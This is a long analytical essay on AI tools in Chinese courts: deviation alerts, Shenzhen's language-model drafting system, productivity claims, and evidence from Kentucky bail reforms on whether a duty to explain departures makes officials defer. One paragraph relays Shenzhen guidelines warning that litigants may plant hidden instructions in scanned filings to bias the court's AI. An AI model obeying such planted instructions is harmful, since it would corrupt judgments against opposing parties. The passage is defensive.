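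Article 11 of the 2018 opinions presents smart warnings as part of the balance between delegating power and supervising its use. Courts were to replace the monitoring of individual people and cases through layers of approval with real-time supervision of the whole court. Alerts arguably intrude less than the old system, because a leader can concentrate on a few unusual drafts and leave other judges alone. Svetlicinii similarly argues that once superiors no longer endorsed each judgment, the courts needed another way to keep results consistent and protect judges from corruption and undue influence.

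The defence is persuasive in cases of corruption, since a judge who has taken a bribe will not ask for supervision. Article 17 directs courts to identify the steps in a case where misconduct could occur and to set up early warnings for them. The defence is also persuasive for simple errors. If a program detects that a draft omits a compulsory fine, the judge can correct it in minutes, and the parties might avoid an appeal.

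Wu's study of Beijing sentences suggests that arbitrary differences between judges are also a problem. But Wu would respect the discretion of judges who stay close to the collective pattern, and supports wider use of the method only with procedural controls on the algorithm. A single alert also cannot show whether the judge was harsh or the crime was unusual.

Some managers Fan interviewed defended tighter supervision on other grounds. One thought that young judges knew the law well but not how to weigh a case's political and social effects, and that leaders' review was mainly meant to teach them. A division chief said that the same policy could produce different results across a country with large regional differences, so some power had to return to higher levels. Neither was talking specifically about alerts. But if leaders respond to alerts with these aims in mind, they may question a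 judgment with no error or sign of corruption.

The same division chief nevertheless disputed that judges' new powers had lowered the quality of their work, telling Fan that quality and efficiency had both improved. Another manager blamed the problems on supporting reforms that had not kept pace. If they are right, courts may still need alerts to catch mistakes, but there is less reason to blame judges' freedom for the problems.

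### Reasons in the file and reasons in the judgment

For example, a thief's parents might take him to the police. The judge treats this as voluntary surrender and drafts a sentence of 6 months. The program misses the surrender and flags the sentence as too lenient. After talking with the division chief, the judge raises it to 10 months.

The defendant receives a judgment that gives ordinary reasons for a 10-month sentence. He does not learn that the judge first thought 6 months was right, that the program made a mistake, or that the chief asked about the case. His lawyer could have explained the surrender in a minute but never had the chance. The defendant can appeal against the sentence, but he cannot challenge an internal exchange he does not know about.

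A reason in a public judgment has to withstand criticism from the losing party and from a higher court that can change the result. A judge who explains a deviation internally is writing for a chief who may help appraise the judge's work. The judge may therefore focus on reassuring the chief that the case will not cause trouble, even if another reason would matter more in law.

Parties can sometimes enforce a duty to give public reasons. Fan cites a 2021 ruling in which Liaoning's high court treated a lower court's failure to respond to a guiding case submitted by a party as grounds for a rehearing. One ruling does not establish a general practice. The party in that case could see that the judgment gave no response, but a party who does not know about an alert cannot complain that the judge failed to answer it or answered it poorly.

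Internal reasons do have advantages. The judge can give them before a mistake harms anyone, and can speak more frankly about colleagues' inconsistent judgments than in public. Staff can also use them to correct the program.

Fan objects that internal supervision moves part of the decision away from the hearing. Leaders and internal bodies follow the court's own workflow rather than the rules of a trial, which let the parties hear and contest the evidence. Supervision is also heaviest in difficult cases, where the hearing should matter most.

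The 2018 opinions partly address this by normally requiring the judgment to include the adjudication committee's decision and reasons. They contain no similar rule for a division chief's questions about an alert, so if the chief persuades the judge to change the draft, the judgment need not mention the conversation.

Fan reports that from 2023 the courts sharply restricted the online publication of judgments, and links this to the renewed emphasis on internal supervision. Parties still receive their own judgments, but lawyers and researchers have fewer to compare when checking whether a court's sentences became more alike after it introduced alerts.

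## What changes when AI drafts the judgment?

A deviation alert responds to a judgment that a judge has already written. A drafting assistant is software that writes all or part of a judgment for the judge to edit and sign. A judge who disagrees with the draft doesn't have to explain why, but does have to write different text, and judges in busy courts have little time for that.

### From templates to language models

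The simplest drafting assistants extract names, dates and sums from the case file and insert them into a standard form. The wording hardly changes from case to case, so a judge can check the result quickly.

Hainan's high court uses a more ambitious system. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it automatically extracts key facts and draws on previous rulings to help draft the judgment, partly to standardise sentencing and legal reasoning. A Hainan judge may therefore start from a draft that already reflects how colleagues decided earlier cases.

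Language models can also propose the disputed issues, the reasoning and even the outcome. The Shanghai specification describes software that summarises each side's claims, lists the points in dispute, links them to statutes and generates fragments of reasoning. The judge can edit each part, add passages from the file and lock the result against further changes by the program. The program then generates a summary of the case from the confirmed parts. But it also generates conclusions on individual legal points before the judge does, and the judge then checks them.

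The Zhejiang design by Wei and colleagues predicts the judgment as well as writing it, so a judge could see the predicted result before stating their own.

It is hard to tell how many courts use each kind. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report on court computing that put the share of Chinese courts using generative AI at 98%. That figure presumably includes template software, since it was only in 2024 that Shenzhen launched what officials call the first language model built for Chinese trials.

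### How the Shenzhen system works

Shenzhen's intermediate court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and assigned 11 judges to it full-time. In an interview with the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, compares these judges to product managers. Liu spoke to about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in contact with them. Much of what outsiders know about how judges use the system comes from this research.

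The court launched the system on 28 June 2024. The developers started from a leading Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, judicial interpretations, judgments, legal scholarship and the SPC's internal question-and-answer service. At launch it was about the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the developers have upgraded it several times since. The system handled only civil and commercial cases at first, but now also covers criminal and administrative ones.

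The system supports 85 procedures, which a fact sheet by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, groups into five modules. The first checks whether a new case meets the requirements for filing. The second organises the file so the judge can read it faster, and the third prepares an outline for the hearing, with some rules for deciding cases built in. The fourth drafts documents from key information that the judge has confirmed. The fifth connects the others and monitors each stage of the case.

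Senior judge Fu Luqi described the hearing tools in *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, a Xinhua report from the system's first year. In a complex loan dispute, the software detected inconsistencies between the loan agreements and the interest rates. Fu asked the parties about them and resolved the dispute in a single hearing.

The system drafts the reasoning after the judge has reached a view. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes three steps: the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The Legislative Council Secretariat also reports that drafts follow the outcome the judge has chosen. So a judge in Shenzhen who has initially decided for the claimant should not receive a draft in which the claimant loses.

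But by the time the judge decides, the software has already summarised the facts, identified the disputed issues and suggested questions for the hearing. If its summary of a tenancy dispute leaves out the tenant's two complaints about a leak, the judge may decide for the landlord even though the software never proposed a winner. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, the scholars Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (陈兵, 徐启迪, 2026) argue that evidence summaries and the ranking of similar cases look like mere assistance but affect the order in which a judge receives information and how the judge understands the case. In Caixin's coverage, the lawyer Li Bin also warned judges against relying on AI summaries alone.

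### Must the judge decide first?

Shenzhen's *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a set of guidelines on AI agents in courts, is the closest thing to a local rule on this order. Agents are programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own, and Shenzhen added one to its system in 2026. Under the guidelines, the agent carries out the judge's decisions. The judge must expressly make every substantive decision about evidence, facts, law and outcome, and the software must block requests for "judgment suggestions" or one-click conclusions. A multi-step process must stop for human confirmation at every key decision.

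The drafters worried that judges would delegate too much. A judge who just tells the AI agent to generate the judgment skips the findings of fact and the legal reasoning. If this became routine, judges would hold the power to decide in name only.

*Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, from the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), describes itself as a reference and doesn't bind other courts. A joint research group with members from the court, SRIBD and two universities wrote it, and Liu Zhuang was one of the two drafters. It also reports that SRIBD has signed a cooperation agreement with the court. The guidelines therefore show what the system's builders consider good practice. No known binding rule requires a judge to record an outcome before opening the software's summary or draft.

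Deciding first keeps a judge from anchoring on the software's proposed result. It may also remove a check on the judge's own first impression, because people often discover that an argument is weak when they try to write it down.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. In the first, some judges received information meant to make them dislike the defendant. This information affected judges significantly less if they had to write their reasons before deciding. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect in a second experiment, which suggests that the time spent thinking may matter as much as the writing. In a third, having someone else write the reasons, as law clerks do for judges in some countries, reinforced the bias.

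Judges can also decide a case first and then have drafting software write the reasons. Liu and Li argue that this may strengthen a judge's existing errors and biases, because the software selects information and builds an orderly argument to support the judge's first view. A model that writes better would make the problem worse. However, their experiment with judges gave mixed results, and Liu told 第一财经 that the effect remains a concern, but there is not enough evidence to prove it. The 2018 experiments make the effect plausible, but they did not involve language models.

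### The Supreme People's Court's own model

The SPC introduced its own legal language model, the Faxin model, in November 2024. It was trained on nearly 160 million published judgments, the Case Database, the Faxin legal database and the internal question-and-answer service. Sprick reports that a publishing arm of the court system manages the project and a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company ModelBest developed the technology.

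Liu's account that Shenzhen's system used a commercial base model fits the dates better than the Oxford Institute's, which says the first version ran on the SPC's model. Shenzhen launched its system five months before the SPC introduced its model, Faxin. Later versions may have combined both models.

Faxin is marketed as offering "correct political orientation" as well as legal accuracy. Sprick thinks judges may find AI guidance especially attractive in politically sensitive cases, because sharing responsibility for a hard decision is comforting. Sprick presents this as a risk and reports no interviews with judges who felt this way.

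There are no public test results for Faxin. On LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, other models predicted prison sentences and calculated criminal damages well but did much worse at citing or applying specific articles of a statute, which are the skills a drafting assistant needs more.

The SPC has also built Shenzhen's functions into its national case-handling platform, and 23 courts were testing them in June 2026 before a general rollout. Dozens more cities are due to receive the system, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, a newspaper report based on a post by the Shenzhen court. In its November 2026 account of its own tests, the SPC did not name the model it used.

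### What the productivity figures leave out

The main figures all come from the courts themselves.

| Reported result | Reported by | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen: time to prepare a document fell from one hour to under five minutes | Xinhua | Which documents, and how long the judge spent checking them |
| Shenzhen: civil and commercial judges finished 49 cases a month in July to September 2024, up 16 | Xinhua | How difficult the cases were |
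| Shenzhen: average time to close a case fell by 38 days by March 2025 | Legislative Council Secretariat | The starting figure, and any comparison with courts that lacked the system |
| Shenzhen: the appeal rate fell by 24% by March 2025 | Legislative Council Secretariat | How often higher courts reversed the judgments |
| Shenzhen: each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, up 249 | Zheng | Errors, reversals and the mix of cases |
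| Hainan: judgments took over 50% less time, the writing of them 70% less, and procedural documents up to 90% less | Oxford Institute | The starting times and the method of measurement |

The rise to 744 cases implies an average of 495 in 2024, an increase of about 50%. The software may well explain much of the increase, but the system was already running for half of 2024, and the courts may also have received more simple cases or settled more disputes through mediation. Xinhua put the usual load at nearly 600 cases per judge, based on over 700,000 cases and 1,173 judges, so the two reports evidently count cases or judges differently.

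The fall in appeals is the only figure that bears on quality, and it is ambiguous. Clearer reasons might persuade more losing parties to accept the result. But parties also appeal less when the sums are small, and the system helps mediators settle disputes before trial, which changes the mix of cases that reach judges. Reversal rates would be more informative, particularly if they were compared for similar cases with and without an AI draft.

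The courts also seem to have used much of the time they saved to handle more cases. If so, judges may have no more time to check a draft than they once had to write one.

### The cost of rewriting

At 744 cases a year, a Shenzhen judge has to finish about three every working day. An eight-hour day leaves about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each case, including time to read the file, hold the hearing and write the judgment.

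If Xinhua's figures apply to judgments, a judge who throws away a draft and starts again loses about 55 minutes. Doing this in one case out of ten would take about 68 hours a year, or eight and a half working days, and doing it in every case would take 85 working days. The loss could be larger, because a difficult judgment takes more than an hour to write, or smaller if the judge can keep parts of the draft.

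Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a deposit, and the judge decides for the landlord because the tenant damaged the floor. The AI's draft reaches the same result but relies mainly on the tenant's late notice, which the judge finds a weak argument. To correct the draft, the judge must return to the evidence about the floor and rewrite the reasoning. Signing it takes seconds, and the landlord wins either way. But if the judge signs, the tenant has to appeal against a reason that did not persuade the judge, and may never learn the real one.

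A judge who leaves an AI draft unchanged adopts the software's text. If a judge ignores a deviation alert, such as one from the Jiangsu platform that the Oxford Institute describes, the sentence they wrote stands unless a supervisor steps in. An alert also gives supervisors a reason to ask questions, whereas a draft can influence a tired judge without drawing a supervisor's attention.

Luo quotes Jiangsu judges using the phrase "multiple-choice justice". The phrase fits this pressure because choosing a ready-made option is quicker than composing an answer, even for a judge who thinks none of the options is quite right.

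However, language models could make it easier for judges to disagree with a draft in some cases. A judge who has second thoughts late in a case can enter the opposite outcome and receive new reasons within minutes, while a judge who had written the judgment without AI would have had to start again. A well-argued draft would also be poor evidence that the result is right, because the same software could have argued the other side nearly as well.

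### Do judges edit the drafts?

The Shenzhen court responds to these concerns mainly by saying that judges review and correct the software's output. Its president, Zhao Juhua, told Xinhua that judges make the ruling and bear responsibility for it, and that the process is traceable.

No known figures show how much judges change the drafts, how often they discard one, or how many errors they find. The system had helped write 160,000 judgment documents by March 2025 and records the process, so the court could probably compare drafts with signed versions. But a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts were good or that the judges were rushed. To tell the difference, other judges would have to check a sample of cases against the files without seeing the draft first.

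Liu considers the risk of invented content very low in Shenzhen, because the software looks up the law in an official database before writing. Chinese judgments also rest on statutes, which are easier to retrieve reliably than a large body of precedents, and many judges who used the system told Liu that it made few such mistakes. This evidence is more reassuring about citations than about whether the software applied the right article to the facts, and it does not replace a measured error rate.

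Errors can also come from the parties. The Shenzhen guidelines warn that a litigant may file papers containing statutes or cases that another AI invented, or hide instructions to the court's software in an image or a scanned page. A draft could then repeat a false authority or favour the party who planted the instruction. For this reason, the guidelines generally prohibit feeding raw filings into an AI agent.

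Judges seem to use the Shenzhen system's language model in cases where the reasoning matters. Some judges who handle small loans told Liu that they had little interest in the system because their cases seldom need complex reasoning. One judge thought it was of little use in very simple or very complex cases, but judges who hear company disputes found it useful in complex ones and used it to write their reasons. There is a strong case for drafting software in routine disputes, where a standard text saves time and leaves little to argue about, but that argument supports templates better than it supports the language model.

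Most of the judges Liu followed became less resistant to the system after trying it. A senior judge in company cases valued its memory, because even someone who takes careful notes can overlook a detail in a long file. Liu also notes that many judges already use commercial chatbots privately, which are more likely to invent content and leak case information. Courts that ban their own drafting tools might push more judges towards chatbots.

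The remaining defence is that the person who signs the judgment is responsible for it. SPC officials repeat this often, most prominently in the president's 2026 work report, and vice-president Deng Xiuming told foreign chief justices the same thing (Supreme People's Court, *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary*, 2025). Lifelong liability gives judges a good reason to read what they sign, but it doesn't give them more time to do it, and they will rarely get into trouble for a poor argument that leads to an acceptable result. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi argue that for human control to be more than a formal signature on the machine's conclusions, the judge has to understand the basis for the output, check the key facts and rules, and be able to reject the output.

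Inexperienced judges may find it hardest to catch and correct the AI's mistakes. The court expected the suggested hearing questions to help them most, but they are also less likely to notice a question the software left out. At the SPC's consultation in November 2026, participants said the assistant demands more skill from judges and creates new problems in training younger staff. A judge who has rarely written reasons from scratch will probably take longer to replace a bad draft, and so be more tempted to sign it.

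Liu proposes publishing all judgments as a safeguard, so that the public can scrutinise them. According to 第一财经, courts posted 19.2 million in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. Publishing more judgments would help lawyers find repeated mistakes and stock phrases, but they still could not tell which sentences the software wrote, or what the judge changed, unless the courts also released the drafts.

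## Does having to explain disagreement make officials follow recommendations?

No known study isolates how a duty to explain departures affects judges' decisions. The closest evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation and still rejected it about half the time. Research in China has mostly looked at whether officials follow software recommendations at all, and the best figures are for prosecutors.

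An official can have several reasons for following a recommendation. Suppose a judge would give a burglar 16 months, but software first suggests 10. The number may anchor the judge, or persuade the judge that 10 months is normal. If the judge has to explain in writing why 16 is better, following the suggestion also saves work. And if the judge fears criticism should the sentence turn out badly, following the suggestion offers some protection, because the software would share the blame. The suggested number and the fear of blame could still influence the judge if the court stopped requiring an explanation, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the duty to explain has any effect.

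### Prosecutors' proposals in Shanghai

Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, used fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service to study how prosecutors and judges used the 206 System, the city's tool for criminal cases, in three settings. They summarised the results in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* in January 2026. A prosecutor enters the details of a case, and the system compares them with past verdicts. It uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect, to recommend a sentence. The prosecutor can use this recommendation when proposing a sentence to the court.

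Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing proposals that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

These judges were responding to a prosecutor and may not have known that software had helped produce the proposal, so the figures don't show how often judges follow their own courts' software. They may not show deference at all. The system was trained on past verdicts, so it should help prosecutors predict what a court would have imposed anyway. Judges would then accept more proposals without changing their minds.

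The mix of cases could also explain some of the gap. Nothing in Wu and Lin's account indicates that cases were randomly assigned to receive AI support. Suppose that judges accept 80% of proposals in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 86% of the AI-assisted cases were simple, judges would accept 75.8% of those proposals. If only 52% of the other cases were simple, they would accept 65.6%. These invented figures reproduce the published gap exactly, even though the software has no effect. Simple cases also take less time, so the mix of cases could explain some of the 23% time saving too.

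Plea bargaining also complicates the comparison. In China's "plea leniency" procedure, which Wu and Lin say covers 87% of criminal cases, prosecutors may show the suspect the software's predicted sentence and offer the lower end of the range for a guilty plea. A judge may then receive a proposal the defendant has already accepted. That is a good reason to approve it, whatever the judge thinks of the software.

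In the fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one. Wu and Lin do not describe any duty on prosecutors to justify a departure. If there was none, the reluctance came from seeing the recommendation, and perhaps also from fear of blame. Wu and Lin also found that officials could use the system as an excuse when something went wrong, because the fault could lie with the algorithm, its developer, or the prosecutor or judge who relied on it.

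### Do Chinese judges use the tools?

Some evidence, however, suggests that judges take little notice of the tools. Wu and Lin list both the use of the 206 System and the accuracy of its output among its problems. Judges have a duty to search the SPC's Case Database, but Zhang Jie (张杰, 2024), in *论“人民法院案例库”应用中的案件事实相似性判断*, finds that they have little motivation to apply its cases, that it holds too few cases, and that judgments often lack reasoning. Yuan, the former court intern, gave up on Shanghai's suggestion tool after a few attempts, and some Shenzhen judges with small loan cases had little interest in the court's language model.

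These accounts include no usage rates, and some are several years old, but they all describe judges ignoring tools that did not help with the case in front of them. A duty to explain departures would change little for a judge who never opened the recommendation, unless the software recorded leaving it unopened as a departure.

Other scholars worry more that judges will defer to the software. Wang Yijue (王熠珏, 2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, argues that sentencing predictions based on the average of past judgments may push judges back towards that average. Wang cites judges in Colombia and India who reportedly adopted the output of ChatGPT and similar tools as their conclusion. For now, Wang would use prediction software only to assist judges and would avoid attaching many conditions to departing from its predictions. The paper makes a legal argument and has no data on how Chinese judges respond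 to such conditions.

Under China's sentencing guidelines, judges are meant to choose a starting point, adjust it for the facts of the offence, and then adjust it again for factors such as surrender. Wang also discusses critics' claim that some judges pick the final sentence by intuition and then fill in the steps to match it. Wang doesn't think this discredits the guidelines, since a judge's first impression may be sound and the steps can still test it. But judges who do this can also decide to depart from a recommendation first and find reasons afterwards. A duty to explain would then add a written reason to the file for every departure without changing the sentences.

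No known study compares Chinese judges' decisions before and after their court introduced case suggestions, deviation alerts, or a duty to respond to them.

### Kentucky's few spoken words

In June 2011 the US state of Kentucky introduced a rule much closer to the one in the newspaper report about China. The program behind it was a simple checklist for estimating the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. A court employee, called a pretrial officer, added up points for such things as a missed court date, a pending case or the lack of a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Kentucky had used some kind of formula for this since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank.

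The officer described the case to a judge by telephone within 24 hours of the defendant's booking into jail, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could always override the recommendation but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website.

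The duty to explain was light. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a judge could satisfy it by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The Intercept (2020) found no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Officers could already tell judges the risk level before the law changed. The law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases, so Albright compared these with high-risk cases, which came with no recommendation. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. The law raised this by about 15 percentage points, while the rate for high-risk cases hardly changed.

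The increase from 31% to about 46% is large, but judges still demanded money or refused release in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. The state had set an ambitious default, recommending leniency in 90% of all cases when judges had been granting it in 32%.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the boundary. A person with 13 points is much like a person with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the boundary than just above it. Part of that gap came from the label "moderate" instead of "high" and from differences in criminal record. Both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, compared with a base rate of 16%.

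The law also required judges to discuss risk levels, which some had previously skipped, so the estimate needed a further correction. Albright estimated that judges had used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. With this correction, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these borderline defendants.

Albright attributes all of this to the recommendation, but the same law also introduced the duty to give a reason, which applied to the same cases. A judge who wanted money bail for someone with 13 points had to reject a recommendation and explain why, but had to do neither for someone with 14. The 30 to 40% is better understood as the joint effect of the recommendation and the duty to explain.

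### Blame or paperwork?

Albright's own explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. The argument rests on a simple model in which a judge demands money bail if

chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of misconduct

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees the release as a mistake, which damages the judge's reputation. But if the law recommended release, the judge can point to the law, so the damage is smaller and the inequality holds in fewer cases. If recommendations only informed judges about risk, they should have had no effect in Kentucky, because judges there already knew the risk level.

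This is a good argument against the idea that recommendations work only by informing people. It does not separate fear of blame from reluctance to explain, because a duty to give reasons would also make officials less willing to depart from a recommendation.

For example, suppose demanding money bail carries a 0.5 chance of detention, and detention is a loss of 2 units to the judge, so the expected loss is 1. Waiving bail carries a 0.2 chance of misconduct, which is a loss of 6, so the expected loss is 1.2. The judge therefore demands bail. If a recommendation to waive bail reduces the loss from misconduct to 4, the expected loss from waiving falls to 0.8 and the judge waives bail. The judge also waives bail if the recommendation offers no protection but having to give a reason for demanding bail adds a loss of 0.3, which raises the expected loss from demanding it to 1.3. A researcher who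 sees only the decision cannot tell which effect produced it.

One group of defendants provides weak evidence that the duty to explain matters. Albright looked separately at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom a judge would struggle to call a flight risk. The new law raised the share of lenient decisions in this group by about 15 points from 66%, so about 15 of the 34 harsh decisions in every 100 cases disappeared. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, it was 15 out of 69. Judges therefore switched to leniency about twice as often where a reason for harshness was hard to find, as one would expect if the duty mattered. But they also had less to fear from releasing these defendants, so a little protection from blame could explain the difference equally well.

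Albright collects anecdotes that support the blame account. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a killing that followed a low bail inconsistent with a risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is to let someone go when a program has rated them high risk. None of these people mentioned having to write an explanation.

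### How long it lasted, and for whom

By early 2016, Kentucky had lost more than half of the initial gain, according to The Intercept, and a local policy researcher told the outlet that judges often ignored the tool. Kentucky's replacement of the checklist in mid-2013 may explain some of the decline. Still, the duty to give a reason remained so easy to meet that it could hardly have kept judges following the default once they lost interest in it.

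Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, measured the shortfall differently. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by four. This is much smaller than the 15 points in Albright's study, mainly because Albright counted decisions not to demand money, whereas Stevenson and Doleac counted people who got out of jail. Some defendants would have paid their bail and got out anyway.

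Overrides also differed by race. Judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash from Black defendants than from white ones, according to 2019 research described by The Intercept. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* likewise reports that moderate-risk Black defendants were less likely to be released than moderate-risk white defendants. The duty to explain did not prevent this. A phrase like "flight risk" fits almost any defendant, and nobody was comparing the reasons judges gave for Black and white defendants.

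Judges also vary a great deal in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study of another pretrial tool, found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who frequently departed from the recommendations gave more weight than the tool did to the defendant's criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. They seem to disagree with how the tool weighs these factors, and having to explain that disagreement might not change their minds.

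Unlike Kentucky's judges, clerks in Polish job centres rarely departed from the computer's recommendation. From 2014 to 2019 the centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could receive. Clerks could change the result, but according to official figures they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Clerks with long queues may have lacked the time to question the profile, trusted the computer or worried about their supervisors. The rate alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and it shouldn't be attributed entirely to paperwork.

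Kentucky's judges had professional standing and strong views about bail, and nobody checked their reasons. A Chinese judge who explains a deviation to a division chief is in a different position, because the chief helps appraise the judge and can delay the judgment. The Kentucky evidence therefore gives good grounds to doubt that a brief, unread explanation makes judges comply with recommendations, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a superior reads the explanation.

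### Experiments on explanations

Recent experiments on AI and explanation have mostly varied whether the AI gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested how advice changes people's moral judgments. AI recommendations without reasons had less influence than the other kinds of pressure in the experiment. When the AI gave reasons, it swayed participants about as much as social pressure did. Interviews suggested that participants had incorporated the AI's arguments into their own reasoning.

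An explanation can also help people use advice well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Natural-language explanations improved this by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not help people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

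The two results suggest a possible problem for judges. A tool that gives reasons for its recommendation gives a judge more to check than a figure alone, but also more to rebut, and a duty to explain departures would make that rebuttal compulsory. This is a guess, because neither experiment imposed such a duty.

Fear of looking bad can also lead people to reject AI advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), online participants classified images over 50 rounds with the help of AI recommendations. Concern about how others would see them led participants to disregard good advice and do worse at the task, even though nobody's opinion affected their pay. Someone who wants to look competent may avoid seeming to need help. The effect of being observed presumably depends on what the observers want to see. A judge who is proud of their professional reputation might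 react as the participants did, but a judge whose chief receives an alert for every departure has an incentive to follow the recommendations.

In Liu's 2018 experiments, which bear more directly on the question, writing reasons before deciding made Chinese judges less biased. But those judges had to write reasons whatever they decided. Under a duty to explain departures, only a judge who already disagrees with the software has to write reasons, so a judge who agrees with it misses the benefit Liu found.

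### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the duty to explain, researchers would have to vary that duty while keeping the recommendation and the audience the same. They could randomly assign judges to six groups, give them all the same case files, and plant errors in some of the recommendations, such as a missed break-in.

| Group | Sees a recommendation? | Must write a reason | Who learns of a departure |
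|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | Never | Nobody |
| Advice only | Yes | Never | Researchers only |
| Private reason for departing | Yes | When departing | Researchers only |
| Private reason for every decision | Yes | Always | Researchers only |
| Reported departure | Yes | Never | A supervisor |
| Reported departure with reason | Yes | When departing | A supervisor, who reads the reason |

Comparing "no advice" with "advice only" would show how much the recommendation itself influences judges. Comparing "advice only" with "private reason for departing" would show the effect of writing a reason when no superior is involved. Comparing "advice only" with "reported departure" would show the effect of fear of blame without any paperwork. The last two rows would show whether a written reason still matters once a supervisor knows about the departure. Having to write a reason might make judges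 bolder, because a judge who can explain a decision may feel safer than one who only appears on a list of departures.

The fourth group tests whether it matters that judges have to explain only their departures. If judges who always write a reason catch more of the planted errors than judges who write one only when they depart, a court could ask for reasons whether judges follow the recommendation or not, and preserve more of their independence.

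Researchers would need to count the errors that judges corrected as well as how often they agreed with the software. A duty to explain that raises agreement from 50% to 55% could be useful if the extra agreement falls on correct recommendations and harmful if it falls on wrong ones. A study would need about 1,560 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each judge decided several cases, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

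A trial in working courts would be more convincing than an experiment on paper, which cannot reproduce lifelong liability or a real division chief. The planned Shanghai software would suit such a trial well. Judges may add a comment when they reject the software's legal guidance. The city's high court could make that comment compulsory in half of its courts, chosen at random, without changing the advice or supervisors' access to it. Judges who had not seen the software's advice could then check a sample of files from both halves.

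## Do these rules turn human review upside down?

Human review exists so that a person can stop a machine's mistake before it takes effect. In some Chinese courts the checking seems to run the other way. Software compares the judge's work with a norm, and the judge has to account for the difference. The argument that this turns human review upside down has four steps:

1. Human review works only if the reviewer can reject a machine's output about as easily as accept it.
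2. The Chinese arrangements put a cost on departing from the output and none on agreeing with it.
3. Judges with little time therefore agree by default, even when the output is wrong.
4. The judge then answers to the machine's norm, although the purpose of review was to subject the machine's output to the judge.

The argument doesn't depend on the written duty in the 2022 newspaper report. A question from a division chief, a delayed judgment or an hour of rewriting would also burden a judge who departs from the AI's output.

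### Must rejecting be as easy as accepting?

Taken literally, the demand for equal effort would rule out much ordinary law, because legal systems often set a normal result and require more of an official who departs from it.

US federal sentencing is a clear case. The US Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that convert the offence and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months. Since the Supreme Court's *Booker* decision in 2005, judges have had to consider the range but have been free to depart from it. Section 3553(c) of Title 18 of the US Code requires a judge to state reasons in open court for every sentence. A judge who goes outside the range must also state the specific reason for doing so and put it in writing.

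The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted some inequality between following the sentencing guidelines and departing from them. In *Rita* (2007), it held that a judge who simply applies the guidelines may not need to explain much, and that appeal courts may presume a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable. In *Gall*, later that year, it barred appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable. Departing therefore takes a federal judge more effort than following the guidelines, but the judge still decides the sentence.

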